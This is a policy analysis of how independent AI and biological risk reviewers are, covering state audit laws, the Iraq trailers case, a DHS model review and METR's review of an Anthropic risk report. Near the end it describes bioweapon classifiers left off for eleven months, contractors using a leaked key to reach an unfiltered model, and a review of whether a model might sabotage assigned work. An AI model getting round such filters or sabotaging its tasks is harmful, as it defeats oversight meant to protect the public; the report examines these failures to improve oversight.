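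A lax certificate may even attract untrustworthy applicants. In the 2000s, websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe for a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared the list of sealed sites with independent data on spam, harmful downloads and other safety problems. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

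Adverse selection means that the people who most want an offer are often the ones the other side would least like to accept. A dubious shop needs a trust seal that a famous shop can do without, and it will get one if the checks are weak. Untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to carry the TRUSTe seal (a likelihood ratio below 1), so visitors should have trusted a site less for displaying it. Edelman found a better result for a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had somewhat stricter requirements.

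There are too few AI developers to repeat Edelman's comparison. But if reviews are voluntary and reviewers are easy to satisfy, the developer with the weakest analysis has the most to gain from a certificate.

### The new American rules

Two states have passed laws about who may audit AI developers and on what terms. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which concerns organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

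| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The developer | Normally the developer; the state designates qualified organisations | Normally the audited company, from a state register |
| Who pays | The developer, but not according to the result | The assessed party may pay, but not according to the result | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee |
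| What the reviewer examines | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and perhaps more | Risks posed by an AI system or model | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law |
| What becomes public | A summary of the audit report | No duty to publish an assessment | No duty to publish the audit report |

Illinois has gone furthest. Its House passed the bill by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, each large developer of advanced models must hire an outside auditor every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee. The law therefore only partly addresses the financial stake, because an auditor whose fee does not depend on this year's verdict may still want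 next year's contract.

The developer must also give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Because the auditor has a legal right to these documents, it does not have to stay on good terms with the developer to see them. But the right covers only what the audit needs, so the auditor's access depends on what the audit is about.

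Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act as a whole. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the broadest reading, in which audits examine the risks of models and the measures against them.

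Only under the last reading would the auditor clearly come close to reviewing the analysis. Under the others, the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the law and the developer's own promises. The law firm Akerman likens this approach to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. An honest auditor could therefore find full compliance even if a badly designed test had led to the wrong conclusion about risk. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one.

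Compliance audits can still find important problems. If a framework promises automatic filters on all of a company's models, an auditor checking that promise might discover a gap like the eleven-month one in Anthropic's classifiers.

It is harder to judge how much freedom the auditor has over its methods. According to Skadden, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in AI safety. Without agreed standards for judging biological evaluations, auditors will either have a lot of discretion or be strongly tempted to limit themselves to what a checklist can cover.

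The Illinois Act is weakest on publication. According to Crowell & Moring, the developer must put a "high-level summary" of the audit report on its website within 30 days. Investors could tell that Wirecard's own summary of the KPMG report was misleading only because the full report was public. The Act also exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law. Some secrecy about biological details is reasonable, but a summary can mislead readers even if it omits nothing dangerous.

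California has taken a lighter approach. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the assessed party pay a market rate if the payment does not depend on the result. It also requires these organisations to reach their conclusions free of the assessed party's control, which is the clearest protection for a reviewer's judgment in any of the three laws. But no developer has to use such an organisation. Each organisation reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but need not report what it found at any developer.

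Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That presumption would have made even a lenient certificate worth money. Under the final law, courts may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This reduces the demand for lenient certificates, but few developers may bother to get certified at all.

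AB 1405 contains the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. People may not work on an audit if the company employed them in the previous 12 months and they had an important role in the matter under audit. Accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead. Earlier versions would also have stopped auditors from joining the company within a year after the audit, but legislators dropped this. Auditors can therefore start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

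The ban on evaluating one's own work could matter a great deal in biology, where outside firms help developers build and run tests. A firm that designed a test should not certify it. However, AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance, so it might not apply to a reviewer hired only to judge whether a model had crossed a biological threshold.

Auditors must also describe the limits of their work, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. With this statement, the public could distinguish a long review of the raw data from a brief look at a summary, but the law requires the auditor to give it only to the audited company, which already knows what it provided.

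California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis from when the Assembly first considered the bill, described third-party audits as a way to "sow trust" in AI systems. Audits may well do this, but the law should also give people a way to tell when their trust is misplaced.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less force than any of these laws. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. A company could keep its promise to have an external auditor by hiring one whom it chooses, pays, directs and forbids to publish, so the promise alone does not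 provide any of the four kinds of independence. The companies could agree to better terms, and an overseer who picked the auditors would be a large improvement.

Every state law leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. On paper, the laws' safeguards look much like those in Gujarat before the experiment, with approved auditors, limits on conflicts of interest and penalties for misconduct. The comparison is a little unfair, since the auditor of a famous AI company has a more visible reputation to protect than the auditor of a small textile plant. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, but they add that recent American history suggests these incentives are not enough without oversight.

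### Can a reviewer be too independent?

A reviewer with no ties to any developer may know little about how developers test their models. Few people understand both virology and how to elicit a language model's capabilities, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or one of its partners. A developer's staff may also speak more openly to a reviewer they know. An outsider could spend the first month learning where the files are, and then mistake a harmless anomaly for a serious problem or miss a real one.

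This is a good reason not to demand complete separation, but it is mostly about familiarity, and a reviewer can know a developer well without depending on it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. A reviewer with a three-year term could get to know a developer's systems well, and the developer could not end the term early because of a bad report. Former employees can also help, since AB 1405 bars only those who recently had an important role in the matter under audit. A biologist who left the developer two years ago could still take part.

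Long relationships can also erode a reviewer's impartiality. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, much less contact than a reviewer would have after months among a developer's staff. A fixed term, with back-checks by someone else, would reduce the risk.

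Access is the harder problem when it depends on the developer's permission. A developer that can withhold files from a reviewer who criticized it last year has much the same power as one that appoints its reviewers. The reviewer may reasonably decide to raise problems privately to keep access, and several years of quiet corrections might do more good than one public complaint. But a reviewer in that position should treat the work as advice and not issue certificates, because readers cannot know what the reviewer left out to keep access. A legal right to see the evidence, like the one Illinois is creating for a narrower purpose, would remove much of this pressure.

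A reviewer can be free to publish without revealing dangerous details. Someone has to remove those details first, but if the developer alone decides what is dangerous, redaction can gradually become a veto on publication. SB 813 has a useful model in its rules for the documents that verification organisations submit about themselves. The organisations may redact material for reasons such as public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as safety allows, and keep the original for five years. If the same rule applied to reviews of secret evaluations, a government official with the right security clearance could later compare the redacted version with the original.

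## Cleared reviewers of secret biological threat assessments

An official who compared a redacted review with the original would need a security clearance. The House Intelligence Committee's *House Report 110-916* (2008) describes a clearance as a decision that someone is eligible to see classified information. Millions of Americans work under one. *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that clearances are meant to prevent leaks, which have led to the deaths of intelligence staff.

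An agency that grants a clearance has judged that a person can keep secrets, but it has not tested whether the person can find a mistake in a statistical model. A nondisclosure agreement with a company is no better as evidence of skill. In DeAngelo's terms, a clearance helps a reviewer discover an error by giving access to the evidence, but it can make the error harder to report by imposing a legal duty of secrecy.

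### Does secrecy make review worse?

One concern about cleared reviewers is that few of them may be independent of the agency whose work they check. Suppose 2,000 people in a country could competently check a biological risk assessment, 100 of them have the necessary clearance, and 60 of those already work for the agency or its contractors. That leaves 40, many of whom will know the people whose analysis they are reviewing. However, 40 good reviewers are plenty for one assessment, and the agency can clear more people if it wants to, so any shortage is partly its own choice.

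People who have spent their careers on the same classified problem may share assumptions, in which case extra reviewers add little. Suppose one in five material errors rests on an assumption that every reviewer shares, so all of them miss it, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the other errors. One reviewer will miss 52% of all errors. Five reviewers together will miss about 21%, but adding more from the same background can't reduce the figure below 20%.

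Researchers in open fields can share mistaken assumptions too. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and diet for decades before two Australian researchers showed that a bacterium caused most of them. But the Australians could read their opponents' published work and publish a reply, which is much harder in a classified field.

An open analysis can attract criticism from people its authors would never have invited to review it. Defenders of secrecy can answer that uninvited critics are often wrong, and that reviewers may be franker when nobody outside will read their comments. An agency can set up a rival team with clearances to attack its conclusions. This can work well if someone has to respond to the team's criticisms, but it does the public little good if officials can ignore the team's report.

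Finally, biological attacks are so rare that experience seldom exposes a bad assessment. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 1% a year when it is really 3%. The probability of ten years without an attack is 90% on the analysts' figure and 74% on the true one, so ten quiet years would barely favour one figure over the other. Publishing the assessment would not solve this problem, since attacks would still be rare. Reviewers can test many parts of an assessment without waiting for an attack, for example by checking its formulas. Their ability to find mistakes matters more because events are unlikely to reveal them.

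Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, but cleared reviewers can still find them. In Iraq in 2003, a group of cleared reviewers found a serious mistake within hours.

### Curveball and the trailers

Before invading Iraq, the American government claimed that Saddam Hussein had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence debriefed in 2000 and 2001. According to Leading to War's timeline, *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, he said that he had worked on such vehicles from 1995 and named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, attributed the story to a chemical engineer, evidently Curveball, who had claimed that Iraq had built seven production units and that three had started work. By then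 the group considered his reliability highly questionable.

President Bush set up the WMD Commission to find out how American intelligence had gone so wrong. The commission had unrestricted access to the documents behind the agencies' judgments, and it noted that postwar searches found no evidence of mobile production facilities. Some of its findings appear in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service had not even tried to validate the claims of the source known as Curveball. Signs of trouble emerged well before the official 2002 intelligence estimate, but analysts resisted them and were "unduly wedded to a source that supported their assumptions". The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that Curveball was not in Iraq at some of the times when he said he was doing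 weapons work there.

Some experts checked whether the laboratories Curveball described could work, but not whether they existed. An American contractor drew pictures of the laboratories from the processes he described, and an independent laboratory judged them to be "workable engineering designs", according to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006). Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the pictures to the United Nations. The commission also referred to a "replication" of the design by contractors and reported that "it works", according to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. FAS reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, later concluded that there was no replica, only the drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that Iraq could have built such a laboratory.

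In April 2003 Kurdish forces near Mosul seized a trailer that looked rather like the drawings, and American troops found a second in May. *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility* (Rhem, 2003) reported the Pentagon's announcement that American and British technical experts could see no function for the first trailer except making biological weapons, although it carried no trace of them. *U.S. Analysts Link Iraq Labs to Germ Arms* (Miller and Broad, 2003) quoted William Patrick, once a senior official in America's own weapons programme, as saying, "There is no doubt in my mind."

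The CIA set out the official public case in *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), a six-page paper written with the DIA and dated 28 May. It described the trailers as the strongest evidence to date that Iraq was hiding a biological warfare programme. Broad (2003) reported that officials were highly confident of this, mainly because the trailers resembled what Iraqi sources had described. The CIA printed photographs of the trailers beside Powell's drawings. But such a resemblance is good evidence only if innocent vehicles would not look similar.

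The paper also argued by ruling out other explanations, a method that the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, called controversial under any circumstances. Elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete and the analysts reject each one for a good reason. The paper's list included the correct explanation, hydrogen production, but discussed it under the heading "Hydrogen Production Cover Story". The trailers probably made hydrogen for weather balloons.

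A day before the date on the paper, a team of nine American and British civilian experts had sent Washington a report that reached the opposite conclusion. Their mission stayed secret until April 2006, when Warrick described it in the *Washington Post* in *Bush's WMD claim belied report*. According to a CBS News summary, the Pentagon sponsored the mission, and its scientists and engineers had experience in all the relevant technical fields. One of them said that within four hours it was "clear to everyone that these were not biological labs". Two days after the team reported, President Bush announced, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction." The team soon finished a 122-page final report. The *Post* said officials shelved both reports and kept describing the trailers as weapons factories for nearly a year.

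The government disputed parts of this. *US Team Concluded Trailers in Iraq Not Mobile Weapons Labs* (2006), a Voice of America report, mentions a denial by a DIA spokesman. The White House called the story reckless and denied that Bush had known his statement was untrue. But the Pentagon confirmed that the team had faxed a report on 27 May, according to *White House denies report on Iraq WMD* (Holland, 2006).

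Whether discovery or reporting broke down depends on the mistake. In Curveball's case, the agencies failed at discovery and judgment because the DIA did not check his story and analysts discounted the warnings they had. The experts the Pentagon cited on 7 May also failed at discovery, since they reached the wrong conclusion about the trailer they examined. But the nine-member team saw the trailers, found the mistake and told its superiors, and reporting broke down between those superiors and the public.

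Officials could reasonably have wanted time to compare the two opinions, since the fax arrived a day before the paper's date and contradicted other experts. This might excuse a delay of a few weeks, but not of nearly a year. Meanwhile, the public had heard from the experts who thought the trailers were laboratories and not from those who disagreed. Even if nobody planned it, the effect is the same as when a developer hires several reviewers and publishes only the favourable review. Reporting the error inside the agency was also risky. According to the Los Angeles Times, CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs.

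The American Spectator's *Talking Trailer Trash*, an opinion article, argues that the *Post* had revealed little new. Opinion had moved towards the hydrogen explanation during 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report accepted it. Cirincione (2003), a critic at the Carnegie Endowment, cited a *New York Times* story from that August headlined "Iraqi Trailers Said to Make Hydrogen, Not Biological Arms". The correct explanation therefore reached the newspapers within a few months, but the technical report did not, and readers had no good way to tell whether the dissenting experts had done better work than the others.

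### The National Research Council and the bioterrorism model

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, and a presidential directive required a new one every two years. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using a computer model built by the contractor Battelle. Critics had already objected to the secrecy of the biodefence centre that produced the assessment, and some feared that other countries would copy the centre's work, according to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019).

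DHS paid the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. The council's committee had 13 members, mostly from universities (National Research Council, 2008). They included statisticians, a physician and specialists in operations research (the mathematics of planning and decisions).

The model was an event tree, a diagram in which each stage of a possible attack branches into several outcomes, each with its own probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that scenario, and multiplying that chance by the estimated deaths gives the scenario's contribution to the risk. For example, a path with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% has a 1% chance, and if it would kill 1,000 people, it contributes 10 expected deaths. The department's tree had 17 stages, and the version for one agent contained 192,928 scenarios, according to *Description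 and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' final report.

The committee had much more than a ten-page summary. It received a classified briefing in August 2006, and members visited Battelle in October. DHS (2008), in its reply to the committee's draft, says that the chairman and another member were sent the classified report that month, with 1,800 pages of appendices. Five committee members write in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), that the committee also interviewed the people who had built the model. But DHS never disclosed a number that the committee needed to reproduce the results.

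The committee became much more critical between its two reports. Its interim report, in early 2007, found the method "adequate but incomplete", in a passage that DHS quotes. The draft of the final report advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The committee explained that it had received the full report only after issuing the interim one. DHS replied that key members had already had it for at least three months by then. If the committee is right, the same experts judged the method much more favorably when they had seen less of the evidence. If DHS is right, the committee published a verdict it would soon abandon even though two members had the evidence. In either case, a reader in 2007 who relied on these 13 names would have been too confident.

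### Which errors were real?

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Academies' short summary of the final report, refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that "have corrupted results". DHS accepted only one of them as a mistake.

That one was in a formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a group has made one successful attack, and each further attempt succeeds with probability *p* until one fails. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, the answer is 10. DHS's formula was 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)², which gives about 1.25. It also gives 1.25 for a group that never fails, when the answer should be infinite. The committee pointed this out at Battelle in October 2006. Battelle's next version had a minus sign in place of the second plus, and its answer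 for 0.9 was 91. (The committee chose 0.9 as an illustration and did not claim that DHS had used it.)

DHS called this a typographical error and said it had no effect on the results, because the assessment reported only relative risks. If two agents have expected deaths of 30 and 10, they account for 75% and 25% of the total, and multiplying both by the same wrong number leaves those percentages unchanged. But the percentages would change if the wrong number differed between agents. In the tree the National Academies describe, the chance of further attacks could vary with how often a group attacks, so a reader would need the underlying figures to confirm that the error cancelled out.

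DHS's defence therefore depended on a practice that the committee also condemned. DHS had normalised its results by dividing each one by the total risk, and it did not publish the total. Without it, nobody could reproduce the results or see whether the country was getting safer. If better defences cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, every normalised figure would stay the same. DHS answered that it had explained the procedure at the committee's first meetings, that the White House wanted relative risks, and that its staff could undo the step at the push of a button. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since DHS had explained how it normalised and the committee wanted the total.

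A larger disagreement was over how the model represented terrorists' decisions. It treated them as random events, like earthquakes, with fixed probabilities supplied by experts. If the government strengthened one defence, the model's terrorists would not switch to a weaker target. The National Academies cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that terrorists adapt. The committee wanted the analysis to derive the terrorists' choices instead of taking them as inputs.

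DHS replied that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had defended this idea in a meeting. It also objected that the committee's alternative assumed attackers always know which choice will do the most harm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an outside critic, made a somewhat similar criticism of DHS's own assessment, which it thought gave little consideration to what was known about adversaries' intentions and capabilities. Competent people can disagree about how to model attackers, though not about the formula.

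The committee also thought the model was too complicated. Expected deaths depend only on the average of each uncertain probability, so an expert estimate of "20%" gives the same result as "equally likely to be 10% or 30%". DHS wanted to keep the ranges because they show officials how unsure the experts are. Both points are correct, and the choice depends on whether officials need to know about that uncertainty.

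DHS's most serious charge was that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. In its draft, the committee criticised a standard type of epidemic model as too complex for the data. According to DHS, the 2006 assessment had used this type for only six of the 28 agents, and the committee had relied on a presentation about possible changes for 2008. Some of the draft's wording closely matched an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard part of that presentation and admitted to "only an hour's exposure to the work". In the published report, the committee thanks Lipsitch for letting it paraphrase his remarks. Parnell and colleagues still defended the criticism after publication, and said that none of the changes in the 2008 assessment would alter the committee's findings. But if DHS is right, the reviewers themselves made an analytic mistake.

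The Academies had other experts check the committee's draft. DHS pointed out that these experts could not read the classified assessment, so they could not have noticed that the committee had described it wrongly. DHS also objected to *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2007), a separate check of the mathematics, because Washburn, a professor of operations research, had attended none of the committee's meetings. This objection matters less, because a reviewer can find a wrong formula by reading it.

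The dispute also shows how small the pool of experts is. To support its reply, DHS polled leading risk analysts. A DHS attachment lists Vicki Bier and John Garrick, apparently among those it polled, but Bier had also reviewed the committee's draft and Garrick had overseen that review. Detlof von Winterfeldt, who summarised the experts' views for DHS, had earlier contributed to the committee's meetings. None of this is evidence of bias, but a reader counting the experts on each side would count some people twice.

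### Publishing the disagreement

DHS inspected the draft for classified information before publication. Its staff also used the inspection to send the Academies their scientific objections, and the committee then revised a few statements that readers might misinterpret. This gave DHS some influence but no veto over publication. The committee still published the wrong formula, the complaint about the missing number and its unanimous conclusion that DHS needed a better assessment. Parnell and colleagues also urged DHS to appoint an independent panel of senior experts to guide the changes and review the results.

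On its web page *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (October 2008), DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations". DHS could decide which recommendations qualified. It had told the committee that it considered most of the conclusions actionable and had already acted on several. But the page linked to the committee's report, DHS's 23-page reply and 287 pages of supporting material, so outsiders could compare the two sides.

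| | Technical team in Iraq, 2003 | National Research Council committee, 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Find out what the trailers were | Review the method of the risk assessment and suggest improvements |
| Method expertise | Nine scientists and engineers with experience in the relevant fields | 13 members, including statisticians and specialists in operations research |
| Access | The trailers themselves | The classified report, briefings and the model's builders, but not the number needed to reproduce the results |
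| Freedom to publish | None in practice; a newspaper revealed the mission three years later | Full report, after a security check by DHS |

Both groups were cleared to see secret material, so clearance does not explain why only the committee informed the public. The team in Iraq had the easier question, since a trailer has a definite purpose and an engineer can inspect it. The team quickly and unanimously reached the correct answer, but the public could not use it. The committee was slower, changed its mind and may have misread part of the model, but its readers learned of at least one real error and could see which of its other criticisms DHS disputed.

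Fixing either problem did not require publishing dangerous details. The government could have announced in June 2003 that nine experts had examined the trailers and unanimously concluded that they were not biological laboratories. DHS could have given the committee the missing number in confidence. A cleared referee could have read both the 2006 assessment and the committee's draft, determined whether the committee had reviewed the wrong model, and published only a yes or no.

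## Outside reviews of AI developers' biological and other risk findings

The National Research Council could publish most of its dispute with DHS. Outsiders who review AI developers depend more on what the company will show them and let them publish, and those terms have changed considerably since 2025. METR's review, the most detailed so far, did not cover biology, but METR listed its objections individually and disclosed the terms it worked under, so readers can see which findings needed access to secret evidence.

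### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. An AI system able to do researchers' jobs could speed up AI development, or work in some other dangerous field, beyond what people could manage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company. METR reviewed this argument from 6 March to 27 April.

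Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer informative because its models already scored near the top. The argument therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

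METR received the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. It also saw an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. The questions had a basic flaw, because the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Sixteen such answers would be just as likely from a group that thought the danger remote as from one that put it near 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

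Five of the 16 employees had initially given a different answer, one that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up only with these five, and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It would have missed any of the other 11 who had also misread the question and would have given a more worrying answer if asked again. Following up in this way can only reduce the number of alarming answers. METR rated this a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

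One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. One missing answer out of 16 would not have changed the conclusion by itself, but METR considered it a significant issue. Anthropic had already disclosed the five unusual answers in its system card, but an outsider could not have discovered the missing one without asking, because the public summary read "none".

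METR raised other objections that needed no secret evidence. It argued that even if Opus 4.6 could not do everything a researcher does, models that carried out all the engineering and experiments could greatly accelerate progress while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted to see the argument for it. It also doubted the accuracy of employees' judgements, because its randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

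METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a whole field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed with four of the five main claims it assessed and was uncertain about the other, that falling short of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

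A one-line certificate reading "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the review's most useful finding, that Anthropic's evidence did not establish its conclusion.

METR's reasons for agreeing would be weaker in biology. A company that had automated a field of research would probably boast about it, so several months without such news is some evidence that it hasn't happened. A lack of news is weaker evidence that no group has used a model to work on a weapon, because such a group would keep it secret.

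### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive details from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto publication. It made no redactions and allowed publication, although METR had called the company's evidence inadequate.

If a developer can veto the publication of outside reviews, readers can infer less from favourable ones, even if the developer rarely uses the veto. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Six of the eight published reviews (75%) are then favourable, compared with six of the ten written (60%). A critical review published under this arrangement is easier to believe, because the developer could have blocked it and had a reason to.

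Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This kind of disclosure makes it harder for a developer to suppress a review quietly, because people expecting the review will notice if it never appears, though they might not learn why.

METR published two versions of the review. The updated version left out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR recommended that people read the original review. Publishing both was helpful because someone who saw only a corrected risk report and the updated review would not know that the original report had misreported a result.

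METR has been more critical in some reviews than in others. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine work it was given, and found the evidence generally clearly represented. METR (2026) notes that it received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, while the public version was missing five passages. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR does not approve everything, but three reviews are too few to estimate how often it would catch a material error.

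### Who has reviewed the biology

The February report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, one about known weapons and one about novel ones. METR reviewed neither, saying it lacked the relevant expertise. It acknowledged that these sections might contain the evidence it had found missing elsewhere. Someone who heard that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report could easily assume that it had checked the biology, so any summary of the review should state its scope.

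SecureBio, which does have the expertise, has published a pilot review of the risk report that preceded August's, apparently the February edition, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters did not report what SecureBio found. On 15 October, two months after the August report came out, SecureBio was still reviewing its chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without a completed outside review of that chapter.

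SecureBio may also have a conflict of interest. It helped develop several of the automated biological tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, including the VCT, according to hugobowne's *SecureBio*, part of an online digest of the model's documentation. If the August chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio would be reviewing some of its own work, which California's new law forbids in the compliance audits it covers. This does not disqualify SecureBio from reviewing Anthropic's conclusions. A test's designers may know its weaknesses best, but they are also the least likely to conclude that it measures the wrong thing. Another reviewer could examine those tests while SecureBio handled the rest.

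### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's February report had a serious omission, an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage that the company disclosed in August. Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and judge the answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons, until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

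The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Employees read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

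This is moderately reassuring, but the reassurance depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which reviewers cannot learn by reading the flagged ones. A small random sample of the unflagged conversations would not help much either. If one exchange in a million were dangerous, there would be 133 of them, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any.

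By Anthropic's own account, the omission was a material error. The company wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the risk at that time as low rather than very low, as it originally did. The blogger Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. A reviewer can easily show that a calculation is wrong, but showing that a risk is low rather than very low is much harder when the boundary between them is undefined.

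Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which it could probably have kept secret. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure by a rival. Zvi also thought better of the company for reporting so many embarrassing failures, provided it was not leaving out the worst ones.

The Next Web does not say who found the gap, but an outside tip exposed a different problem on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Tips also uncover more employee fraud than any other method, and a person who works with a system every day may notice something that no reviewer thought to ask about.

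A reviewer who read only the February report would have had little chance of finding the missing filters, because the analysis could be consistent and still omit the platforms. The reviewer might have asked which traffic the classifiers did not cover, but if the staff did not know about the gap, they would have answered incorrectly in good faith.

Someone with access to the systems could have done better by comparing the total traffic on each platform with the number of exchanges the classifiers had checked. A platform with millions of exchanges and no checks would have stood out immediately. The classifiers' own logs would not have been enough, because the same setting had stopped them from recording anything. This comparison requires no knowledge of biology, but it does require permission to look at the company's systems, which a review of a biological chapter might never include unless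 somebody had already thought that the filters could be off.

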